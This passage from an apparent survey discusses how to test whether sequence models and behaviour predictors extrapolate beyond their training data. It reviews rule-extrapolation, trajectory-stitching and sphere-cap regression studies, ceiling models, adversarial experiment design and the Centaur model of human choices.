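These figures depend on a deliberately loose definition, which counts two sequences as equivalent if their outputs match on at least 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required a 95% match instead, the group with no equivalents by that definition scored 84%, because many weaker overlaps remained. They found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, when it predicted the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped much more if it included other programs that did the same job as the test programs.

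In the grid of players and games, a reciprocator makes the same moves in every game, so a model can pass by ignoring the game's name. Passing rules out a model that ties each rule to particular games, but it doesn't show that the model combined anything. To require that, the game has to change what players do. For example, if everyone in game 3 defects in the last ten rounds, a reciprocator there produces records unlike those of any training player. A change doesn't help if it makes a held-out player behave like one in the training data. If players in game 4 did the opposite of what their rule says, the held-out contrarian would play exactly like a reciprocator in game 1, who is in the training data. With simulated players, the tester can check for such overlaps by giving test and training players the same partner moves and comparing their action probabilities.

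Most behaviour predictors output the next action immediately, which makes them more like the direct models. They may not fail as badly, because predicting one action is easier than producing a whole string exactly. A useful comparison would still be a model trained to output the player's rule and the game's effect before predicting the action.

### Breaking one rule and keeping another

The parts of a combination can also be rules that apply to a whole sequence. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences that always followed two rules, then gave them an opening that broke one. In one artificial language, the number of a's equals the number of b's, and all the a's come first. The opening "bbaab" breaks the order rule however the sequence continues, but adding one more "a" makes the numbers equal. A model shows rule extrapolation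 if it still completes the sequence in a way that satisfies the unbroken rule.

Since such an opening has zero probability in training, the training data don't determine how it should continue, and models with the same test loss can disagree. Mészáros and colleagues compared transformers with three designs that carry a running summary: the LSTM (a widely used recurrent network), its newer extension xLSTM, and Mamba. The table gives the share of completions that kept the unbroken rule:

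| Unbroken rule | Broken rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Same for round brackets | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
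| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | Alphabetical order | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

No design was best throughout. The transformer's poor results in the top two rows aren't really failures to extrapolate, because it kept the even-number rule only 39% and 16% of the time even on ordinary openings, probably because transformers have trouble telling odd from even counts. All four designs were perfect on ordinary openings for the equal-numbers rule for a's and b's, so the drop to between 0.30 and 0.66 does measure extrapolation. These figures are somewhat high, since Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest rule accuracies instead of those at the end of training.

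A behavioural version of this test could train the model on players who never defect before their partner does and always defect in the last round. The tester would then give the model a player who defected in round one, before the partner had, and check whether it still predicts a defection in the last round. As the transformer's results show, the tester should first check that the model's predictions follow both rules on ordinary records.

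### Joining routes that were recorded separately

Suppose some people's recorded routes lead from A to B and other people's lead from B to C, but nobody's leads from A to C. To get from A to C, a model must join the two, which researchers call trajectory stitching. A common model for such tasks is a behaviour predictor used as an agent. It takes a situation and a goal as input, predicts what the recorded people did on the way to that goal, and takes the predicted action.

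In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) treated stitching as a recombination problem, in which the start and goal are both familiar but never occur in the same route. They proved that such a pair can remain absent however much data the same agents supply. They also found that most test pairs in D4RL, a standard set of mazes, already occurred in its training data. So they recorded new data in which each agent stayed in its own region of a maze, and tested models on routes between regions.

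Decision Transformer, a supervised model that takes a history of events as input, did poorly on these routes, as did RvS, a simpler supervised network. Neither ten times more data nor extra layers helped Decision Transformer much. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) attributes an earlier failure of Decision Transformer to its use of the whole history. In the training data, no history that began at A continued to C. Behaviour predictors use the history in the same way, so they may have the same problem.

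Ghugare and colleagues improved results by up to 2.5 times by altering the training examples. They took an example with goal B, found another route passing close to B, and replaced the goal with a later point on that route, such as C. The move from A towards B then also became an example of heading for C. This method needs a reasonable measure of which situations are close to each other. It also adds the missing pair, A and C, to the training data, so success on that pair no longer shows that the network can recombine routes by itself. Moisio and colleagues make the same point about augmentation in language tests.

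Value learning takes a different approach. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward expected after action $a$ in situation $s$. Temporal-difference methods update each estimate from the next one:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Once the model has learned that C is reachable from B, this value spreads back to situations before B, including those on other people's routes. Monte Carlo methods instead use the total reward that followed on the same route, so researchers generally assumed that they couldn't stitch.

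Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found this too simple. Their agents moved boxes between adjacent quarters of a board in training and between diagonal quarters in the test. With one box, a temporal-difference method was nearly perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method fell to 0%, partly because agents moved some boxes ahead of the others and reached arrangements that had never occurred in training. The test therefore measured how agents coped with unfamiliar situations as well as whether they could stitch.

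In another test, the agents could solve the task without leaving familiar arrangements. They practised moving two boxes with a third already in place, then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did well, and larger networks narrowed the gap further. This doesn't contradict the finding that extra layers didn't help Decision Transformer, because these agents learned values and collected their own data as they trained, while Decision Transformer imitated a fixed set of recordings.

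### Does a new combination count as extrapolation?

No success in a recombination test would count as extrapolation under Marcus's definition of the training space, but success on the contrarian would count under the convex hull definition. Lake and Baroni took a position between these. They credited networks with a "mix-and-match" ability on the random split but reserved the term systematic generalization for cases like "jump". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that even SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) grades the splits, saying that the random one probably tests a weak form of systematicity and the one with a held-out word a strong form.

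Researchers also disagree about what a failure means. Moisio and colleagues discuss a proposal by Geiger and colleagues that a test is fair only if training shows each operation applied to every kind of input it will take in the test. By that standard the COGS test is unfair, and a model that fails it has made no mistake. Moisio and colleagues reply that people readily understand sentence structures they have never seen, so it's reasonable to expect the same of a model. That argument is weaker for behaviour, because a rule of grammar applies to a phrase wherever it occurs, but a person who reciprocates in three games might not do so in a fourth. A failed forecast of behaviour may therefore mean that the tester was wrong about how the parts combine.

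Pruthi and colleagues' proposal is the most useful for a tester because it can be checked. They count a combination as new only if it does something that no training combination does. If a model correctly predicts a player with such a combination, it has reused parts of what it learned, because neither picking a known type nor averaging several can explain the result. But reusing the parts doesn't require extending any of them beyond the range seen in training, so a model could predict the contrarian perfectly and still forecast 90% cooperation for the player who cooperates 98% of the time.

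## Testing behaviours outside the range of the training data

A single result with the 98% player would give little evidence of how far a model can extend a behaviour, or how much training data it needs to do so. A better test is to widen the range of the training data in steps, train a new model at each step, and measure each model's error on players increasingly far outside that range.

### Widening the range in steps

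Suppose again that each player cooperates at random with a fixed probability. Four models train on the same number of records, the first from players with probabilities across the range 40% to 60%, and the others from ranges of 30% to 70%, 20% to 80% and 10% to 90%. Each model then receives long records from players who cooperate more often than anyone in its training data.

The tester can work out beforehand how well a model could do without extrapolating. If its forecasts never leave the training range, the best it can do for a player beyond that range is to forecast the rate at the edge. For a player with true rate $p$ and a range that ends at $q$, this costs

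$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

nats per action more than knowing the true rate. The table gives this minimum extra loss:

| Highest rate in training | 70% player | 80% player | 90% player | 98% player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 70% | – | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 80% | – | – | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 90% | – | – | – | 0.05 |

A model that reliably does better than these figures must have made forecasts beyond the edge of its training data. Players just outside the range are poor test cases, because a forecast at the edge is almost right for them. If the range ends at 60%, even a perfect model needs a few hundred predictions to show a clear advantage on the 70% player. The forecasts should also rise with the players' true rates, since a model that multiplies two cues can produce forecasts beyond the edge that are unrelated to the player's true rate.

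### Caps of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, using regression tasks instead of players. Each task was a hidden vector of ten numbers, scaled to length 1, so every task was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a transformer had to infer the task from example pairs. Goddard and colleagues gave it up to 50 pairs.

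Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks from a cap of the sphere (all the points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole). A 90° cap is half the sphere and a 180° cap is all of it. They trained 12 models, with caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each model on tasks from 5°-wide bands at increasing angles from the pole.

The models began to succeed everywhere on the sphere once the training cap reached about 120°. With smaller caps, they predicted new tasks accurately inside the cap, but their predictions got worse outside it. With larger caps, the error was low and about the same at every angle, including the far pole. The researchers had also considered that the models might fail outside the cap, for instance by treating each new task as the nearest training task, or might improve gradually and do best only when trained on the whole sphere. A second run with new random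 starting weights and new training tasks gave consistent results.

The change was not completely abrupt, since models trained on caps of 45° or more already had some success outside them. Its position also depended on the setting:

| What the models learned | Approximate cap needed |
|---|---|
| Linear tasks, exact outputs | 120° |
| Linear tasks, noisy outputs (variance 0.25) | 135° |
| Two-way classification | 135° |
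| Small nonlinear networks, all parameters on one sphere | 60° |
| Small nonlinear networks, a separate sphere for each layer | 135° |
| Linear tasks from the whole sphere, inputs from a cap | 105°, with erratic results |

The 60° figure is hard to compare with the others because in that setting tasks near the two poles resemble each other more than they resemble tasks near the equator.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so these models extrapolated only to the remaining 6%. The share of the surface covered doesn't seem to matter, though. In three dimensions the change still came at around 120°, where the cap covers only 75% of the surface, while a 105° cap in ten dimensions covers 78% and was not enough. Transformers with two, three and ten layers all changed at about the same angle.

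Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models to see how the size of the cap interacts with the number of training tasks, four for each combination of 12 caps and 10 pool sizes from 4 to 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. With enough tasks, models trained with a small cap succeeded only inside it, while those trained with a large cap succeeded everywhere. A tester who varied only the number of training tasks could therefore see good results on new tasks inside the cap and never learn that the model fails outside it.

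Models trained on small caps had one advantage, which was that they beat ordinary least squares on short records from inside the cap, because least squares assumes nothing about where the task lies. Models trained on large caps performed about as well as least squares. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a similar trade-off, in which training data with more extreme tasks improve predictions far from the typical task and worsen them for ordinary ones. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) also finds that specializing in the structure of the training tasks makes models less robust outside them. A behaviour predictor that is slightly worse on familiar players may therefore be better on unfamiliar ones.

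### Why beating the ideal predictor is evidence

Low error outside the cap is more convincing when we know what a model could achieve there by picking or averaging. Goddard and colleagues compared their transformers with the ideal predictor for the cap, which treats all tasks in the cap as equally likely at the start and all others as impossible. Like the memorizing predictor, it averages the possible tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples.

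Goddard and colleagues write that this average must itself lie in the cap. That isn't quite right, because an average of points on the surface of a sphere lies below the surface. The average lies in the convex hull of the cap, which is the part of the solid ball on the cap's side of a flat cut. Along the line through the two poles, the hull reaches down to $\cos\phi$, while the far pole is at $-1$. With the inputs they used, the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the estimate and the true list, so at the far pole the ideal predictor's error is at least

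$$(1+\cos\phi)^2$$

This is 0.25 for a 120° cap. Without noise, the ideal predictor does even worse, with an error of about 1, because it selects the single task in the cap that fits best.

The same lower bound on error applies to any predictor that picks one training task or averages several. A transformer whose error is below the bound must therefore have extrapolated, meaning that it used a task that is not an average of its training tasks. This evidence is strongest for caps just above the threshold. For a 150° cap the bound is only 0.018, so a predictor that averages training tasks could still be nearly right.

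*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) makes an earlier, weaker version of this argument. It reports that a transformer trained on 32 million random tasks in 20 dimensions reached an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The best single task among those 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model was not simply picking one training task. But an average of several might have given a much lower error.

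With perfect training, the transformers would have become the ideal predictor for the cap, which fails at the far pole. They succeeded there only because their training did not reach that ideal. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior over tasks would explain the behaviour they found.

### What the tasks still have in common

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of when such success is possible. They drew each training task from one of several subspaces, which are flat sets of tasks through the origin, such as lines or planes, rather than from caps. They worked out the best weights for a simplified one-layer transformer and calculated its error on new tasks, assuming very long records.

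What matters in their theory is the span of the training subspaces, meaning every task one can build by adding and subtracting training tasks in any amounts. On any test subspace they built inside the span, the error fell to the level of the noise, even where the training data had no tasks at all. If the test subspace was tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error was

$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

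where $q$ is the number of dimensions in the span and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In effect, the model learns in which directions tasks can vary and ignores the part of a new task that points elsewhere. With ten dimensions and no noise, a tilt of 30° gives an error of 2.5. A tilt of 90° gives 10, the same as predicting zero every time.

Ordinary GPT-2 transformers followed the same pattern when Kwon and colleagues trained them on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. Transformers trained separately on three cosine waves also followed it, with low error on sums of those waves. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose transformer trained on separate waves did badly on several sums. Kwon and colleagues used records of 150 examples, while the errors Zhang and colleagues reported came from 31 to 40 examples, which may explain part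 of the difference.

The span is much larger than the convex hull, because it allows negative weights and weights of any size. The contrarian, for example, is in the span of the three training types and is outside their hull only because one of the weights is negative. Kwon and colleagues conclude that apparent extrapolation occurs because the test tasks were already in the span.

That can't fully explain the sphere experiment. Even a 15° cap contains ten linearly independent tasks, so it spans the entire space, yet the transformers needed a cap of about 120°. One likely reason is that Kwon and colleagues drew tasks symmetrically around zero, so each task was as likely as its opposite, whereas a cap of less than 90° never contains both a task and its opposite. Being in the span therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for success in these experiments.

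Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, say that the predictions of ordinary networks typically level off at the edge of their training data. In their example, a network that has seen cannon shots at speeds from 30 to 60 predicts a shot at 65 that falls short. They instead train a network on pairs of tasks, so that it learns how a given change in speed alters a trajectory. It can then start from a known shot at 60 and apply a change of +5. This turns extrapolation into recombination, because the network has seen both the starting point and the change before. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, apply a similar idea to long tasks. A model may be able to solve a new task in familiar steps, though errors add up along the way.

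Neither method works for an arbitrary new task. Ousherovitch and Wang's method, for instance, assumes that the same changes recur throughout the family. If a behaviour predictor built this way succeeds on the 98% player, its success is partly due to the designer, who decided that going from 90% to 98% resembles changes among the training players.

The tasks in the sphere experiment were closely related. They were all linear with inputs from the same distribution, and only the ten numbers differed between them. The equivalent for behaviour is a player who follows a familiar rule with a new rate. A player who follows a new kind of rule, such as tracking which move the opponent tends to make after each previous one, would be a different test.

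A model can still fail on new cases that share a formula with its training data, as Yadlowsky and colleagues showed with extreme-frequency waves. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems did much worse than gradient descent, a standard step-by-step method, when only the distribution of the target values changed.

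### Distance and difficulty

Error can rise or fall beyond the training range for reasons unrelated to extrapolation. Suppose a model never forecasts more than 90% cooperation. Its loss is 0.325 nats per action on a player who cooperates 90% of the time, but 0.149 on one who cooperates 98% of the time. The loss falls even though the forecast is now wrong, because the second player is more predictable. A tester who plotted raw loss against distance from the training range would conclude that the model improves outside it. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a model trained on rates from 80% to 100% would have a higher loss on a 60% player even if it forecast that player's cooperation rate exactly.

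CellARC (Lžičař, 2025), a benchmark with separate interpolation and extrapolation tests, shows how this affects a published comparison. Its tasks are built from cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change in steps. One rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours' colours. A model sees five examples of a row before and after the rule is applied, then predicts the result for a sixth row.

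The interpolation test resembles the training data. For the extrapolation test, Lžičař selected the hardest cases, based on how few of the local patterns in the sixth row appeared in the examples, how active the rule was, and how much the colours varied. All the rules in this test are chaotic, compared with 59% across the whole data set. One family, in which the new colour depends only on the sum of the neighbouring colours, makes up 86.8% of the test and about 24% of the training data. So most of the extrapolation test comes from a family of rules that is also in the training data, and the test differs mainly in being harder.

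Methods with no training make this visible, because they have no training range to leave:

| Method | Interpolation accuracy | Extrapolation accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 58.0% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Lookup table built from the five examples | 52.5% | 29.8% | 57% |
| Always the most common colour | 50.4% | 28.2% | 56% |
| Copy of the input row | 32.7% | 18.0% | 55% |
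| Random colours | 29.7% | 17.6% | 59% |

The transformer lost about the same share of its accuracy as a baseline that always answers with the most common colour. Its lead over the baseline shrank from 7.6 points to 4.2, and some of this may be a failure to extrapolate. But the examples in the extrapolation test also give less information about each rule, which would shrink the lead of any method that learns from them.

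Still, a model can do better on the test than the transformer did. On a sample of 100 cases from each test, GPT-5 scored 62.3% and 48.1%, while the transformer scored 61.2% and 28.1%. Lžičař acknowledges that the split ties difficulty to a particular mix of families and proposes tests with balanced families. A test of behaviour could similarly match players inside and outside the training range on how predictable they are. For instance, a model trained on rates from 0% to 90% could be tested on a 2% player and a 98% player, who are equally predictable.

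### Ceiling models

When matching isn't possible, the best remedy is a ceiling model, which has the same design but is trained on data from the target region. It shows how well the network can do there when the region isn't new to it. In blend tests, the comparison models whose training data included some blends served the same purpose.

Researchers more often subtract a model's score on the new kind of data from its score on fresh data of the training kind. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for testing models under realistic changes, explains that this comparison is misleading because the new data may be harder as well as less familiar. In one of the data sets, models learn to find heads of wheat in photographs from Europe and are then tested on photographs from other countries. If wheat grows more densely there, the heads are harder to find, and even a model trained on local photographs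 would score lower.

*WILDS* describes two kinds of ceiling. The first comes from training only on the target region, which gives the cleanest comparison but needs as much data from that region as the main model had from its own. The second needs less, because it replaces only part of the original training data with data from the target region and keeps the total the same. It may set the ceiling slightly too low, because the network has to fit both regions at once. On the wheat photographs, this second ceiling was 63.3% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for the model that had not trained on the new countries. Both models were tested on the same kind of photographs, so most of that gap must come from the difference in their training data.

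In a widening-range test, the tester needs a ceiling for each target region, and can use the same ceiling model at every step. With simulated players, the tester can generate as many records as needed, so this can be a model trained on the whole range from 0% to 100%. The tester then subtracts the ceiling model's loss from the main model's loss on the same records. For the model that never forecasts above 90%, the difference is close to zero on the 90% player and about 0.05 on the 98% player, which reveals the failure that raw loss concealed. If the ceiling model also does badly compared with the exact reference, the records are too short or the network is unsuitable, and the test can't show whether the main model extrapolates.

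*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines two ratios for measuring how well predictors of human choices transfer to new domains. Both start from the error of a model fitted in one domain and tested in another. Transfer deterioration divides that error by the error of the same model fitted directly to the new domain. Normalized transfer error divides it by the lowest error that any of a set of models achieves when fitted there. Reporting both is safer, because a model that ignores its data and always guesses 50% has a transfer deterioration of 1, the best possible value, but its normalized transfer error is above 1 if another model in the set has a lower error when fitted to the new domain.

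Their ceilings are somewhat too high, because each model is scored on the same data it was fitted to, and a very flexible model can fit the noise in that data. With enough data, the tester can avoid this by fitting the ceiling model on some of the target records and scoring it on the rest.

### Searching for the worst case

All these tests require the tester to know in which direction to leave the training range. Human behaviour can vary in too many ways for the tester to know this, and random sampling wastes effort on similar situations. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (Godara, Callaway and Mattar, 2026) uses the current model to determine what to test next.

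In their experiment, people watched a sequence of zeros and ones and tried to predict each next item, 50 times. The source of each sequence, which they call an environment, switched between two hidden states. Four numbers defined it: the chance of leaving each state and the chance of producing a one in each. A small recurrent network learned to predict what people would guess. The procedure is a loop:

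1. Collect guesses from 100 people in a simple starting environment, where each item is independent of the last.
2. Fit the network to all the human data so far.
3. Let the network play the guessing game itself in other environments, and compare its accuracy with that of an ideal learner.
4. Choose the environment where the network falls furthest behind the ideal learner.
5. Run that environment with 100 new people, add their data, and return to step 2.

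The quantity in step 4 is the regret

$$d(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = J(\pi^{\text{IL}}, \mathcal{M}) - J(\pi, \mathcal{M})$$

where $J$ is expected accuracy in environment $\mathcal{M}$, $\pi$ is the fitted network and $\pi^{\text{IL}}$ is the ideal learner. The search can't look directly for the environment where the network predicts people worst, because nobody has played there yet. It assumes instead that people will do well wherever the ideal learner does, so a network that plays badly there must be missing something that people can do.

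The search first selected an environment in which zeros and ones alternated almost perfectly. A network that has learned only to track how common each symbol is predicts poorly there. The search then selected alternation with one noisy state, long stable stretches with rare switches, and a constant symbol with occasional exceptions. Next came a mirror image of the noisy alternation, and by then the search had more or less converged, after about six rounds including the starting one. In every selected environment, people guessed better than the network fitted to the earlier data, which supports the assumption behind the method.

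In total, 1,400 people took part, 100 in each of 14 environments: the starting environment, five chosen by the search and eight drawn at random. Godara and colleagues formed ten comparison sets, each containing the starting environment and five of the random ones. To measure a network's deficit in an environment, they subtracted the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the best network there, an approximate ceiling on performance, from the network's own NLL. They then compared networks by their largest deficit in any environment. The adversarially trained network had a smaller worst-case deficit than the randomly trained ones at every number of training environments.

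This comparison somewhat favours the adversarial method. The random networks were tested on the five adversarial environments without having trained on them, whereas the only environments new to the fully trained adversarial network were randomly drawn. A fairer test used two new sequences, one with switches and false alarms and one that alternated with occasional repetitions. The adversarial network matched people's choices more closely than the comparison network on both, with a third less training data. However, Godara and colleagues used only two sequences and chose them partly by hand.

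The method also needs an ideal learner. A good approximation was possible for sources with two hidden states, but the ideal is much less clear for bargaining, say, or a long game against another person. If people adapt badly to an environment, the network may have a large regret there because it correctly reproduces their weakness. Convergence only means that the search keeps returning to similar environments within the chosen family, so people may still do things there that the search is not designed to find.

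With simulated players, a tester can search over players instead of environments and use the generalizing predictor as the reference, which removes the assumption about people. If the model behaves like the memorizing predictor for the 10% and 90% types, a search over all fixed rates would pick the 50% player. On long records of that player, the model's loss is about 0.51 nats per action higher than necessary, ten times the excess for the 98% player. This is a serious failure, but it is inside the training range. To test extrapolation, the tester has to limit the search to rates below 10% or above 90%, where it would pick players who never or always cooperate.

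## Grading held-out tests by distance: predictors of human choices

For people, a tester can only guess what the memorizing and generalizing predictors would be. The tester can still order several held-out tests by how much they share with the training data, and compare the model with simpler predictors and with random guessing on each test. The best-known example is Centaur, a 2025 language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments.

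### Centaur and its training data

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They first assembled Psych-101, which contains 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's whole session as plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and usually its result. The experiments include lotteries, memory tests, sorting tasks and many bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown payouts.

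The fine-tuning left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained small matrices added to them, which had 0.15% as many parameters as Llama. Only the words that recorded a human choice counted towards the loss, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

At each level, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and, where they could, with a cognitive model, a short formula from psychology for one kind of task. These are the average losses in nats, with the cost of guessing added:

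| Test | Responses | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Varies by task |
| New cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three-armed bandit | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | None | 1.61 if there are five options |

The losses are comparable within a row but not within a column, because people are more predictable in some tasks than in others.

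### How far each test reaches

The test on new participants held out 10% of the people in each experiment. Centaur had trained on other people's choices in the same experiments, so a model that had learned only the common ways of doing each task could score well. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama fine-tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions, did no better than plain Llama, so the gain depends on the behavioural data, not on fine-tuning in general.

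The comparison with cognitive models is somewhat uneven, because each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to a participant's earlier choices. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice without the participant's other choices as input. Centaur then only matched the cognitive models, so adapting to the individual probably explains much of its lead in those experiments.

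The new cover story changed the wording of the two-step task by replacing spaceships with magic carpets, which appear nowhere in Psych-101. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, list the published scores for the spaceship version as 0.50 for Centaur, 0.61 for Llama and 0.60 for the cognitive model. All three predictors did almost as well with the carpets. The cognitive model does not use the story as input, so its steady score suggests that people were about equally predictable in both versions. Centaur passed a test of whether it depends on particular words, but the structure of the task was familiar.

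The three-armed bandit, known as Maggie's farm, changed the structure of the task. Psych-101 contains no bandit with three options, but it has bandits with two, four, eight and thirty, so the new task falls within that range. The training data also includes a task with three possible answers, in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. A bandit with fifty options would test whether Centaur can extrapolate to more options than any bandit in its training data.

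Centaur's lead over the cognitive model, 0.42 against 0.98, is less impressive than it looks, because Binz and colleagues took the cognitive model's parameters from the most similar training experiment, which had two options. The cognitive model had to extrapolate to three, while Centaur had training examples with both fewer and more. Fitting the cognitive model to some of the Maggie's farm data would show how much of the gap comes from the theory and how much from the borrowed parameters. The comparison with Llama is fairer, and Centaur's gain there is 0.20 nats.

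Logical reasoning is the furthest of the four from the training data. Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logic problems out of Psych-101, although it includes problems about probability and causes. But the test's questions come from the same original study as a grammar test in the training data, so Centaur may have been trained on the same format.

Binz and colleagues also placed their test experiments on a two-dimensional map of Psych-101, computed from the text of each prompt up to the first choice. Like any two-dimensional plot, the map can hide whether a point is outside the data. It also reflects wording, so the carpet version could land far from the spaceship version even though people face the same decisions in both.

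### The guessing line for logical reasoning

The logic questions are based on the Law School Admission Test. If each has five options, a model that ignored the questions and gave every option 20% would have a loss of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. Centaur's loss of 1.65 would then be slightly worse than guessing and Llama's 1.92 worse by 0.31, so guessing would have improved on Llama by more than Centaur did.

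People who answer such questions aren't choosing at random, so a good predictor should beat this line comfortably. If people pick the right answer half the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other four options, a predictor given the right answers and this success rate would have a loss of 1.39.

The random-guessing loss of 1.61 is correct only if every scored response was a choice among five options, which may not be the case. According to Oh and Gobet, the grammar test from the same study mixes five-option questions with self-assessments, in which participants type a number. If the logic test does the same, Centaur's average loss of 1.65 includes responses that are harder to predict. For example, if one response in ten were a number with a loss of 3 nats, Centaur's loss on the five-option questions would be (1.65 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 1.50, which is better than guessing. Binz and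 colleagues drew a line for random guessing in their plot but didn't give its value in the text.

The published average therefore doesn't show whether Centaur has any skill at predicting people's answers to logic questions. It does show that fine-tuning helped, but a gain over Llama can come from learning which words are valid answers. If Llama gave a fifth of its probability to words that weren't, that alone would raise its loss by 0.22 nats, most of the 0.27 that separates it from Centaur.

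Oh and Gobet report an extreme failure on this kind of test by Socrates, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on social-science surveys. The smaller version's loss on Psych-101 averaged about 15 nats per response, compared with about 1 for guessing. Oh and Gobet attribute this to its training, which taught it to predict how a population answers instead of following one person's choices. A loss that large probably also reflects an unfamiliar answer format.

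A tester can separate the two by rescaling the model's probabilities for the valid answers so that they add up to 1, and reporting the loss before and after. Scoring each kind of response separately, against its own guessing baseline, also helps.

### Half a million responses from one new task

The test on Maggie's farm gave a t statistic of −204, so the standard error of Centaur's 0.20-nat gain is about 0.001 nats. Although this calculation treats one person's responses as independent, the result is strong evidence that Centaur would beat Llama again on more data from the same experiment, but very little evidence about whether it would do so on another new task.

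Suppose a tester measures the gain on $J$ new types of task, with $P$ participants in each and $n$ responses from each participant. If the types are a random sample, the variance of the average gain is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\omega^2}{JP} + \frac{\sigma^2}{JPn}$$

where $\tau$, $\omega$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the gain between types, between participants and between responses. Collecting more responses per person shrinks only the last term. With a single type, the first term stays at $\tau^2$ however many people take part, and one type can't even show how large $\tau$ is. The sample size that matters for a claim about new tasks is therefore $J$, the number of held-out types. Simulated players are no different, since a million rounds from the 98% player are still evidence from one outside type.

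Counting successes gives a rough idea of what a given $J$ can support. If a model succeeds on all $J$ types, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is $0.05^{1/J}$:

| New types, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 18 | 85% |

Binz and colleagues ran six more such tests, covering moral dilemmas, economic games, two learning tasks with naturalistic materials, questions about everyday behaviour and a long sequential decision task. Centaur scored better than Llama on all nine tests, although the difference on the sequential task could easily be chance (p = 0.144). The consistent result across the nine tests is much stronger evidence than any individual t statistic.

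But the calculation assumes that the nine tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, although the model's developers chose them. The two learning tasks also come from the same study, so they may provide less evidence than two independent tasks would. Success here only means beating Llama, and a model may be able to do that on the logic test without doing better than guessing.

### A larger sample of experiments

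*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced Psych-201, a collection that allows a better test. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101, and researchers contributed the data through an open call. The test portion of each data set is 10% of its participants, up to 100. However, the experiments added since Psych-101 are all new to a model trained only on Psych-101, whether the responses come from training or test participants.

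On new tasks from this collection, Centaur improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 in Cohen's $d$, the difference in average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. The standard error was 0.10, and because Binz and colleagues average over experiments, it reflects variation in the gain between tasks. The gain is 2.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 204 for Maggie's farm, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.48. This estimate is more useful than the one for Maggie's farm to anyone who wants to apply Centaur to a new experiment.

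The gain also seems to vary a lot between data sets. The study lists about 110 data sets outside Psych-101. If the average includes all of them, a standard error of 0.10 implies a standard deviation of about 1 between data sets, so a few tasks with very large gains could account for much of the result.

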